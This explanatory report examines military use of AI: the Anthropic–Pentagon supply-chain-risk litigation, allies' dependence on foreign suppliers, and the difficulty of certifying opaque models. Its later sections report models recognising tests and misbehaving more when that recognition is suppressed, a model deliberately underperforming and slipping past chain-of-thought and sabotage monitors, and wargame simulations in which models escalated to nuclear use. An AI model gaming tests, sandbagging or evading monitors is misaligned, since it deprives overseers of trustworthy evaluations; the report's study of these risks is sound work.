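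This argument shows that a developer has real power over a model before delivery, but not that Anthropic hid anything in Claude or meant to. Lin found that the government had no "articulable basis" for thinking so. Trained refusals would be a clumsy way to enforce these two limits. A model can refuse a request that reveals its purpose, but if Claude is asked to label the vehicles in an image, it may be unable to tell whether a person or a weapon will act on the labels.

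Replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok puts a different company in the same position as Anthropic, because every developer shapes its models in training. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to the government, Anthropic differed from other developers because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

The argument about trust has some merit. A buyer who can fully inspect a product has little need to care what its maker thinks, but nobody can fully inspect a language model, so the Pentagon has to rely partly on the maker's good faith. A cautious buyer would take into account that the maker has objected to some of the military's plans. But Anthropic stated its objections openly, and a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to announce its disagreements first.

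### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because Congress requires disputes under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The California case covered the section 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's announcements of 27 February. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation and the announcements, but her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing.

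The final rulings came a month apart and went opposite ways.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The Pentagon acted on the refused contract term |
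| Fair process | Anthropic should have had notice first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Outcome | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010, when it was worried about attacks through the global market in computer equipment. It defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this definition covers hidden sabotage, not a company that openly argues about contract terms.

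She also found that Hegseth had skipped the safeguards in the statute. He had to consider less drastic measures and tell Congress why they would not be enough, but the record contains only a bare statement that none were reasonably available. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed the order for military contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

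Lin made her block permanent and refused the government even a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She did not order the Pentagon to take Claude back, and nobody in the case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor.

The D.C. Circuit applied a broader statute, Section 4713, from 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or manipulate its use. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, so a supplier who deliberately trains a model to refuse tasks is manipulating it, whatever the reason. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", RedState reports, but he thought manipulation in this sense was a "certainty", not just a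 risk.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", MeriTalk reports. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach by the department", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas, seemed more worried about the technology, which she called "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

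The majority's best point is that Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the other, and courts normally assume such a difference is deliberate. But the majority's reading has no obvious limit. Every software company decides what its product will not do, and every leading AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, suppliers' main remaining protection is the rule that an exclusion must be necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Courts are reluctant to second-guess a defence secretary on either condition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest a narrower set of threats.

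Henderson's reading would also leave a gap. A supplier with good motives can still sell a model that refuses an order at a critical moment, and the Pentagon would have to deal with that refusal under ordinary purchasing rules. In California, the government argued that those rules were too weak to keep out a company that supplies its contractors but has no direct contract with the government. Lin pointed out that existing rules restrict subcontracts with banned suppliers, and that the record contained no explanation of why they would fail here.

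The courts differed partly because they applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin considered more of the government's conduct, including the President's order to agencies with no role in defence and posts that called Anthropic "radical left" and arrogant. She also noted that the usage limits had been in place for two years, and that the record did not mention a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and saw the Pentagon as a buyer responding to Anthropic's refusal of a term. Both accounts may be partly true, since the Pentagon wanted the term and was plainly also angry about the publicity.

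On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from, and the court had not announced a decision by then. Until it does, contractors who use Claude in Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain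 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### What each side could do to the other

Anthropic could refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, which at first gave it bargaining power. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for six more months even though it was calling Anthropic a security threat, and it kept negotiating after the designation. But Anthropic's bargaining power shrank each week as work moved to other models. It was also limited from the start, because Anthropic could withhold future versions but could not take back the copies it had delivered.

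The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, and this threatened far more of the company's business than one contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. One partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. These figures come from a litigant, and the government answered that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this answer little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

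The best argument for the Pentagon is that soldiers need to know before an operation whether their tools will work, and that in a democracy elected leaders and the law decide what the military may do. A supplier that forbids certain uses adds a second, unelected authority, and disputes over what its terms mean can arise during an operation. The Maduro episode was a mild example, but it left officials unsure whether Anthropic thought its contract allowed an operation that was already under way. The Pentagon had several competent suppliers to choose from, so it had little reason to keep the one whose terms it disliked.

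The best case for Anthropic is consistent with most of that. The company agreed that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Anthropic claimed only the right not to sell a product for uses it considered unsafe, as a maker of aircraft parts might refuse to certify a part for loads it was not designed to bear. The designation matters because a developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails. If a company can lose its other customers for warning that its model is not ready for a task, other developers have a reason not to give such warnings. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks.

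The Pentagon's threat worked as well as it did because other developers were willing to accept the clause. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force a company to supply him.

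## How exposed are countries that rely on foreign AI suppliers?

A military that buys AI from a foreign company also depends on that company's government. The Pentagon could threaten to compel Anthropic under American law, but a European defence ministry has no such power over an American company. The American government might also use its power over the company against the ministry's wishes.

A supplier's government can use export controls to restrict other countries' access to AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy and required licences to send the weights of the most powerful proprietary models to many of them. The rule largely exempted 18 close partners, including Britain, France and Germany, but not Poland, a NATO member that borders Russia. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in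 May, before companies had to comply. Poland lost nothing, but decisions in Washington had changed its expected access to chips and models twice in four months.

The US government can also demand data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company that receives a valid order must hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them with keys that only they hold, but this helps less with a language model, which normally has to process unencrypted input.

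A buyer that loses access has little recourse. It can sue for breach of contract, but a supplier that obeyed its own government's order may have a good defence, and a judgment years later would not help forces already deployed.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The best-documented case of a company cutting off an army's service during combat involves satellite internet, not AI. Ukrainian forces use Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX, to communicate, stream drone video and aim artillery. In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025). Three people familiar with the order said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, long-range artillery units struggled to hit targets, and an attempt to surround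 Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed, though Ukraine later retook it.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. A few months earlier Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The three anonymous sources believed he was worried that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike, which some senior US officials also feared. Witnesses near the front confirmed that connections failed, although one remembered an outage of several hours and another of several days. Only the three sources link the failure to an order from Musk.

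This incident was separate from a better-known dispute over Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there to stop an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that the area had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. But even in Musk's version, the head of a private company decided whether a Ukrainian operation could use the network.

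The Pentagon began paying for Starlink coverage in Ukraine in 2023. Ukraine's forces also began using Starshield, a military version that runs over the same satellites. According to Сега's *Ограниченията на Starlink за Украйна паднаха* (2026), Musk says the US government owns and controls Starshield, while SpaceX controls Starlink.

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection when moving faster than about 160 km/h. SpaceX had given no warning, according to defence ministry sources cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors, Defense Ministry in contact with US*. Mediafax's *Ucraina negociază cu SUA eliminarea restricțiilor Starshield* reports that Ukraine had recently found an effective way to intercept Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones, which can exceed 400 km/h, by using Starshield to steer fast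 drones. The speed limit made these interceptors too slow to do this well. Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the terminals were working above 400 km/h again, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

It is still unclear who imposed the limit. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request, and Trump said "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon".

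The refinery explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ukraine does not use Starlink for its long-range refinery strikes, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*, so the speed limit could have put pressure on Kyiv but could not have stopped the strikes directly. The motive may also have been commercial, because a more expensive version of Starshield for aircraft has no speed limit. Ukraine's air defence was weaker for ten days, and the country did not know whom it had to persuade. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said during talks with SpaceX and the Pentagon that Ukraine could "only guess" who influenced the decision.

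### Microsoft and Unit 8200

AI was more directly involved in 2025, when Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine, reported that the unit was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that by July the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands.

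In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that its first investigation into its work for Israel's defence ministry had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records and had not opened any of the ministry's files. The records contained evidence about the ministry's use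 of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft, although it ran the servers, could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the findings unchanged. The company had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft also promised better checks before signing national-security contracts.

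Critics thought Microsoft had done too little. SecurityWeek reported that Hossam Nasr, one of the employees who lost their jobs or were arrested after protests, told the Associated Press that the company had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit". Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a letter in which several rights groups urged Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

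An Israeli security official said that Microsoft's decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had a reason to play down the effect, but the account fits how the data was handled. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the stored calls out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, and it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. The unit had weeks of warning and expected another company to take its business, but a buyer with a specialised system and no warning would have done much worse.

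Israel also has a government cloud project, Nimbus, in which Google and Amazon run data centres inside the country. The Israel Democracy Institute argues that this does not give Israel control, because the providers could still decide that a military use breaks their rules and cut off the service from California. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* suggests that Google and Amazon accept more extensive security work than Microsoft. That makes the companies less likely to object, but a contract with Google would not bind the US government.

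### A model on the buyer's own machines

Starlink and Azure depend on the supplier's equipment, so SpaceX can drop a terminal from its network and Microsoft can close a subscription to its data centre. A language model on a military's own isolated servers does not have this dependence. On the evidence before the California court, Anthropic could not reach the Pentagon's copies of Claude, and Microsoft's admission about customers' own servers suggests the same is true of ordinary software. An overnight cut-off like the one in Ukraine is therefore unlikely for software on such servers, unless it has to contact the supplier periodically to renew its licence.

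If the supplier or its government withheld updates, engineers or replacement chips, the system would get worse over months, which might give the buyer time to switch suppliers.

Data from an ally can stop much faster. The United States paused some intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, and in October 2026 it threatened to do so again if Ukraine kept striking Russian energy sites, Сега reports. A guarantee that nobody can switch off the software would not protect an ally that used Maven if Washington cut off its satellite imagery. The software would keep running but might have far less to analyse.

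### What European buyers have chosen

European governments have reduced their dependence in different layers of the system. None has removed it from all of them.

| Buyer | Layers that remain foreign | Layers under more local control |
|---|---|---|
| NATO (Maven) | Integrator, chips, some of the available models | Classified network, choice of model |
| Britain (Palantir, Google) | Integrator, cloud technology, chips | Data and data centres |
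| France (Mistral) | Chips, some of the server hardware | Model, operation of the system |
| Germany (Google cloud, ChapsVision) | Cloud technology, chips, integrator for domestic intelligence | Military data and data centres |

**NATO** chose an American system because it was available. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) reports that NATO's communications agency finalised the purchase of Palantir's Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after defining what it needed. Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA* reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's transformation command, said he knew of no real competitor to Palantir. NATO says Maven accepts models from several suppliers, including France's Mistral and America's Meta, so it has more choice of model than of the company that integrates them.

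A week after the Starshield limits began, Louis Mosley, who leads Palantir's British and European business, tried to reassure NATO's members. "There are no kill switches," he said, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). He said that neither Palantir nor the US government could "reach in and switch it off", and that customers could run the software without Palantir's staff. Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu para operações* (2026) notes that this is the company's assurance, not an independent technical finding. The claim is plausible for software on an isolated network. NATO could test much of it by running Maven for a month with no connection to Palantir or help from its staff.

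Vandier thinks the European debate confuses reliance on one supplier, reliance on infrastructure from outside Europe, and control over data, according to Adevărul's *Europa, în genunchi în fața gigantului Palantir*. Systems that work together would make NATO countries less reliant on one supplier by letting them switch. Reducing reliance on outside infrastructure will take far longer, because Europe does not make the advanced chips it needs and is short of cloud capacity. For now, he wants Europeans to make sure they own their data and decide who sees it.

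**Britain** has been among the countries most willing to buy American software. Along with Sweden and the Netherlands, it supported NATO's use of Maven while France and Germany worried about dependence, according to RTVI's *НАТО внедрило систему ИИ Palantir для слежения за ВС РФ*. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir worth up to £750 million to the company over five years. The same month Google won a contract to provide the ministry with a cloud service that keeps data in Britain. This protects the data better than an ordinary cloud service, but Britain still depends on two American companies for the software.

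**France** has gone furthest towards a national supplier. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces access to Mistral's models, which will run on French-controlled infrastructure. An American order to Anthropic or OpenAI would not affect these models. But the ministry's classified AI supercomputer uses Nvidia chips and was supplied by the French telecoms company Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. If the United States stopped exporting chips, France could keep using the ones it has, but it would struggle to expand its computing capacity or train larger models.

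**Germany**, like France, has so far declined to adopt Maven for its own forces. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum said that giving industry personnel access to national German datasets was "out of the question". Germany's domestic intelligence service chose the French company ChapsVision over Palantir, so its integrator will still be foreign, though from within the European Union. In 2025, the German military's IT company, BWI, signed an agreement with Google for an isolated version of its cloud. Germany therefore seems to object less to American technology itself than to outsiders having access to its data.

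### Why an ally might accept the dependence

Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that American commands already plan with Maven. If a NATO headquarters used a separate European system, its staff might have to convert plans and target lists before Americans could use them, which takes time and introduces errors. The two systems could exchange data through common standards, but armed forces would have to agree on those standards and maintain them.

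A national alternative may also be worse. According to BIN.ua's *НАТО приймає на озброєння систему штучного інтелекту Palantir*, experts regard France's military data system, Artemis, as an alternative to Maven and not a direct competitor. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said he did not understand how Germany thought it had the "luxury" of choosing ChapsVision. He was talking about a sale Palantir had lost, but a country that expects to fight soon does have to consider how many years a weaker system would set it back.

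European forces also rely on the United States for satellites, air-to-air refuelling and much of their intelligence. If Washington withdrew all of this along with its AI in a war, a language model built in France would replace only a small part of what they had lost. Money for reducing dependence on the United States might be better spent first on satellites, refuelling and intelligence.

These arguments are strongest for a NATO headquarters under an American general, where Washington would damage its own operations by disabling Maven. They are much weaker for a country that might fight without American support or against American wishes, as Ukraine has. Such a country needs a backup that can do the same job. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters that buyers want the best product at the best price in peacetime, but that "in wartime, you want redundancy." Ukraine already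 uses the European satellite service OneWeb, but OneWeb cannot yet support Ukraine's fastest drones.

### China's different dependence

China's military can use strong models from domestic developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many of these models have published weights, so the People's Liberation Army can run them on its own machines without a foreign supplier's permission. In October 2025 Reuters reviewed Chinese patents, research papers and procurement documents and found widespread military interest in DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco, for instance, had presented a support vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could drive itself at 50 km/h. These documents are good evidence of what the military wants and is experimenting with, but they do not show how many systems its units use.

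Open weights have also given Chinese researchers access to American models. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them once the researchers had the weights, whereas Microsoft could close Unit 8200's subscription.

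China's main foreign dependence is on chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Reuters found that institutions linked to the Chinese military still cited Nvidia chips covered by the controls, but could not tell whether the institutions had bought them before the restrictions. Nvidia said that small numbers of old, second-hand chips enabled nothing new. Chinese companies such as Huawei make alternatives, but US controls also limit the equipment China can use to make them. A chip shortage mainly hinders training large new models and serving many users at once, and does much less to stop a military unit from running an existing model.

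Having its own developers does not assure China that their models will work in combat. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed Chinese-language articles by defence experts. Many of them doubted that commanders could trust AI whose reasoning they did not understand. They also worried about poor military data, weak testing and enemies who would deliberately deceive the systems. The review predates DeepSeek's rise, and newer models are far more capable, but they do not by themselves solve these problems, because even domestic developers cannot fully explain their models' outputs.

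## Why is an opaque model hard to certify for military use?

A military that controls its own AI still has to decide whether the AI is good enough to use. Armed forces usually decide this by testing equipment against written requirements in known conditions. They want assurance, which means confidence, based on evidence, that a system will do what is needed in stated conditions. Tests give much less assurance about a general-purpose language model than about a truck, because users can type almost anything into the model and nobody understands it well enough to predict its responses to inputs that testers did not try.

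### How certification normally works

Suppose an army is buying a truck. It sets requirements, such as carrying five tonnes for 500 km without refuelling, and operating conditions, such as −30°C to 50°C on roads and rough tracks. In developmental tests, engineers check whether the truck meets those figures. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers drive it on realistic missions. These tests assess whether equipment is useful in combat, not just whether it meets its specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO. The army then freezes the truck's configuration. If the manufacturer later changes the engine, somebody has to decide which tests to repeat.

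Testers don't need to try a truck at every temperature, because engineers know how engines and metals behave between the tested points. A truck that starts at −30°C and at 0°C will almost certainly start at −15°C.

The army can't define operating conditions for a language model as it would set a temperature range for other equipment, because nobody can specify everything that staff might ask or paste in. Testers therefore can't tell whether their questions are a fair sample of later use. They also can't calculate how the model will handle inputs they haven't tested. A model may summarise two similar reports correctly and get a third wrong because of an odd phrase, and no engineering formula predicts which phrase will cause an error.

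Requirements are also harder to write. An army can require accurate summaries, but what counts as accurate depends on the report being summarized, so an expert often has to grade the summaries one by one.

An opaque model is harder to certify when it has many uses. The computer-vision models that draw boxes around vehicles in Maven are also opaque, but they have one narrow task, so testers can collect thousands of images from the relevant region, label the vehicles and count the mistakes. They can't do this for a model whose tasks range from drafting plans to translating intercepted messages.

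Keeping a model's configuration fixed is easier than it sounds. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that an installed copy of Claude does not change on its own, contrary to Emil Michael's warning in his memo on Anthropic that the model could "drift", or degrade as the company introduced new data. But an unchanged model may still get worse at its job if conditions change, for example if an enemy fields a new drone after the model's training ended.

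### What a clean test record proves

Testers often want to know how far they can trust a system that has passed every trial. Suppose the model fails at some unknown rate *p* and the trials are independent, so that one result gives no information about the next. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can find the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

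(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1 per cent. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need roughly 47,000 trials.

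Whether a bound is good enough depends on how often people use the system. In spring 2026, staff ran about 180,000 sessions a week with the agents they had built on GenAI.mil. For simplicity, each session in the table counts as one chance to fail.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures a week |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 180 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 18 |

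Eighteen errors a week would be acceptable in memos but not in target identification. Grading the answers also takes a long time. If an expert needs five minutes to check each one, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Testers can have another model do the grading, but then they have to test that model too.

Even these figures are optimistic, because trials of a language model are rarely independent. Testers often write a few scenarios and reword each one many times. If 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios in ten wordings each, and the model responds the same way to all ten wordings, the testers effectively have 30 trials and the bound is about 10 per cent. In practice the bound will be between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on how closely the results within each scenario agree.

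Wartime conditions may also differ from test conditions. Suppose that 300 trials without a failure represent peacetime work well, but that 10 per cent of wartime inputs are of a kind the testers left out. The model could then fail on up to 1 per cent of the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar one, for an overall failure rate of up to 10.9 per cent. An enemy can make this worse by finding a single input that breaks the model and using it repeatedly.

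Each new version adds to the work because test results do not carry over automatically. Testers would need another 30,000 graded trials to keep supporting a rate of 1 in 10,000, and Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Testers can reuse their questions, and a good record for the old version is some evidence about the new one, but nobody can reliably measure how strong that evidence is.

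### What different kinds of access allow

Testers can learn more if the developer gives them more than a box to type in.

| Access | What testers can establish | What they still can't |
|---|---|---|
| Black box: inputs and outputs only | How the model behaves on the inputs they try | Why it behaves that way, or what it does elsewhere |
| Weights | Whether the installed copy is the one they tested, and how it behaves when they retrain it or alter its internal signals | What most of the internal patterns mean |
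| Training data | Whether it contained the test questions, and which languages, regions or weapons it barely covers | What the model learned from it |

Access to the weights helps testers most when they are searching for failures. They can calculate which small changes to an input would most affect the output, which is much faster than guessing. They can also retrain a copy of the model to remove its refusals, then test for abilities it didn't show before.

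Knowing what is in the training data helps testers avoid misreading a high score, which may reflect memorisation rather than skill if the model was trained on the test questions and answers. Records of the training data can also reveal tampering, though no kind of access can reliably rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

Interpretability researchers study a model's weights and internal signals to try to work out what it is computing. In principle, their work could give testers a theory that covers untested cases, as engineers have for trucks, but it is nowhere near that yet. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their method of tracing a model's computation gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the mechanism. Testers can use such methods to investigate a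 suspicious behaviour they already know about, but not to show that a model has no undiscovered dangerous behaviour.

### When a model can recognise a test

A truck performs the same on a test track whether or not anyone is recording the results, but a machine controlled by software can behave differently when it is tested. In 2015 American regulators caught Volkswagen selling diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it.

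Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often tell test material from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The experiment measured only whether models could tell the difference when asked.

Some evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic found that the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to that suspicion, Claude misbehaved more often in some of the tests. A good test score may therefore partly reflect how artificial the test looked. Military testers have plenty of genuine past requests, and can reduce the problem by running them through the real interface.

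Developers can also monitor a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. They can have a second model scan this text for signs of trouble. Even when the text does not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, it can reveal a plan that does not appear in the answer.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that this check was weaker for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in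 monitorability.

The evasion results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade, so they show what it can do, not what it tends to do. But *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage of the system card which says that OpenAI's standard evaluations also found a decrease. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in innocent-looking text. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour the monitors missed.

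Models' reasoning may become harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at Astra's reported use of a "looped" design, in which a model runs its data through the same layers several times before it writes the next word. The model can then do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. A military that plans to rely on reading a model's reasoning would do well to require readable reasoning in its contracts, because developers have a good commercial reason to adopt a cheaper design even if it leaves less to read.

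### What crisis simulations have found

Some tendencies appear only when someone puts a model in the right situation. Researchers have looked for a tendency to escalate conflicts, which matters a lot to armed forces.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a language model run eight fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

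All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly, even when the scenario began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4, from the same developer, took no violent action in that scenario. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions 7 per cent of the time. A tester who approved one of these three GPT models would have learned very little about the other two.

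These models are now long out of date, and Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept. They said different prompts or further training could have made the agents more or less aggressive. They also couldn't explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed so much, in part because OpenAI had not disclosed enough about the models' training data and safeguards.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London tested newer models with a more elaborate game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at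 once. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose move it had changed.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

The last column is misleading without context. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

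GPT-5.2's results are the most interesting for certification. In games without a deadline, it was restrained, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games and losing every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. A tester who had run only the open-ended games could reasonably have certified GPT-5.2 as cautious, perhaps too cautious, and would have been badly wrong about how it behaved under a deadline, which crises usually have.

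Payne's percentages are based on only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself. Claude never started an all-out war, but by the rule of three its true rate in such games could still be about 20 per cent. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario, although he thinks the pattern is consistent enough to point to the deadlines. The rules made bluffing easy by requiring an announcement and a separate action, and the briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Escalation often worked, so it was a sensible strategy for a model that treated the task as a game to win.

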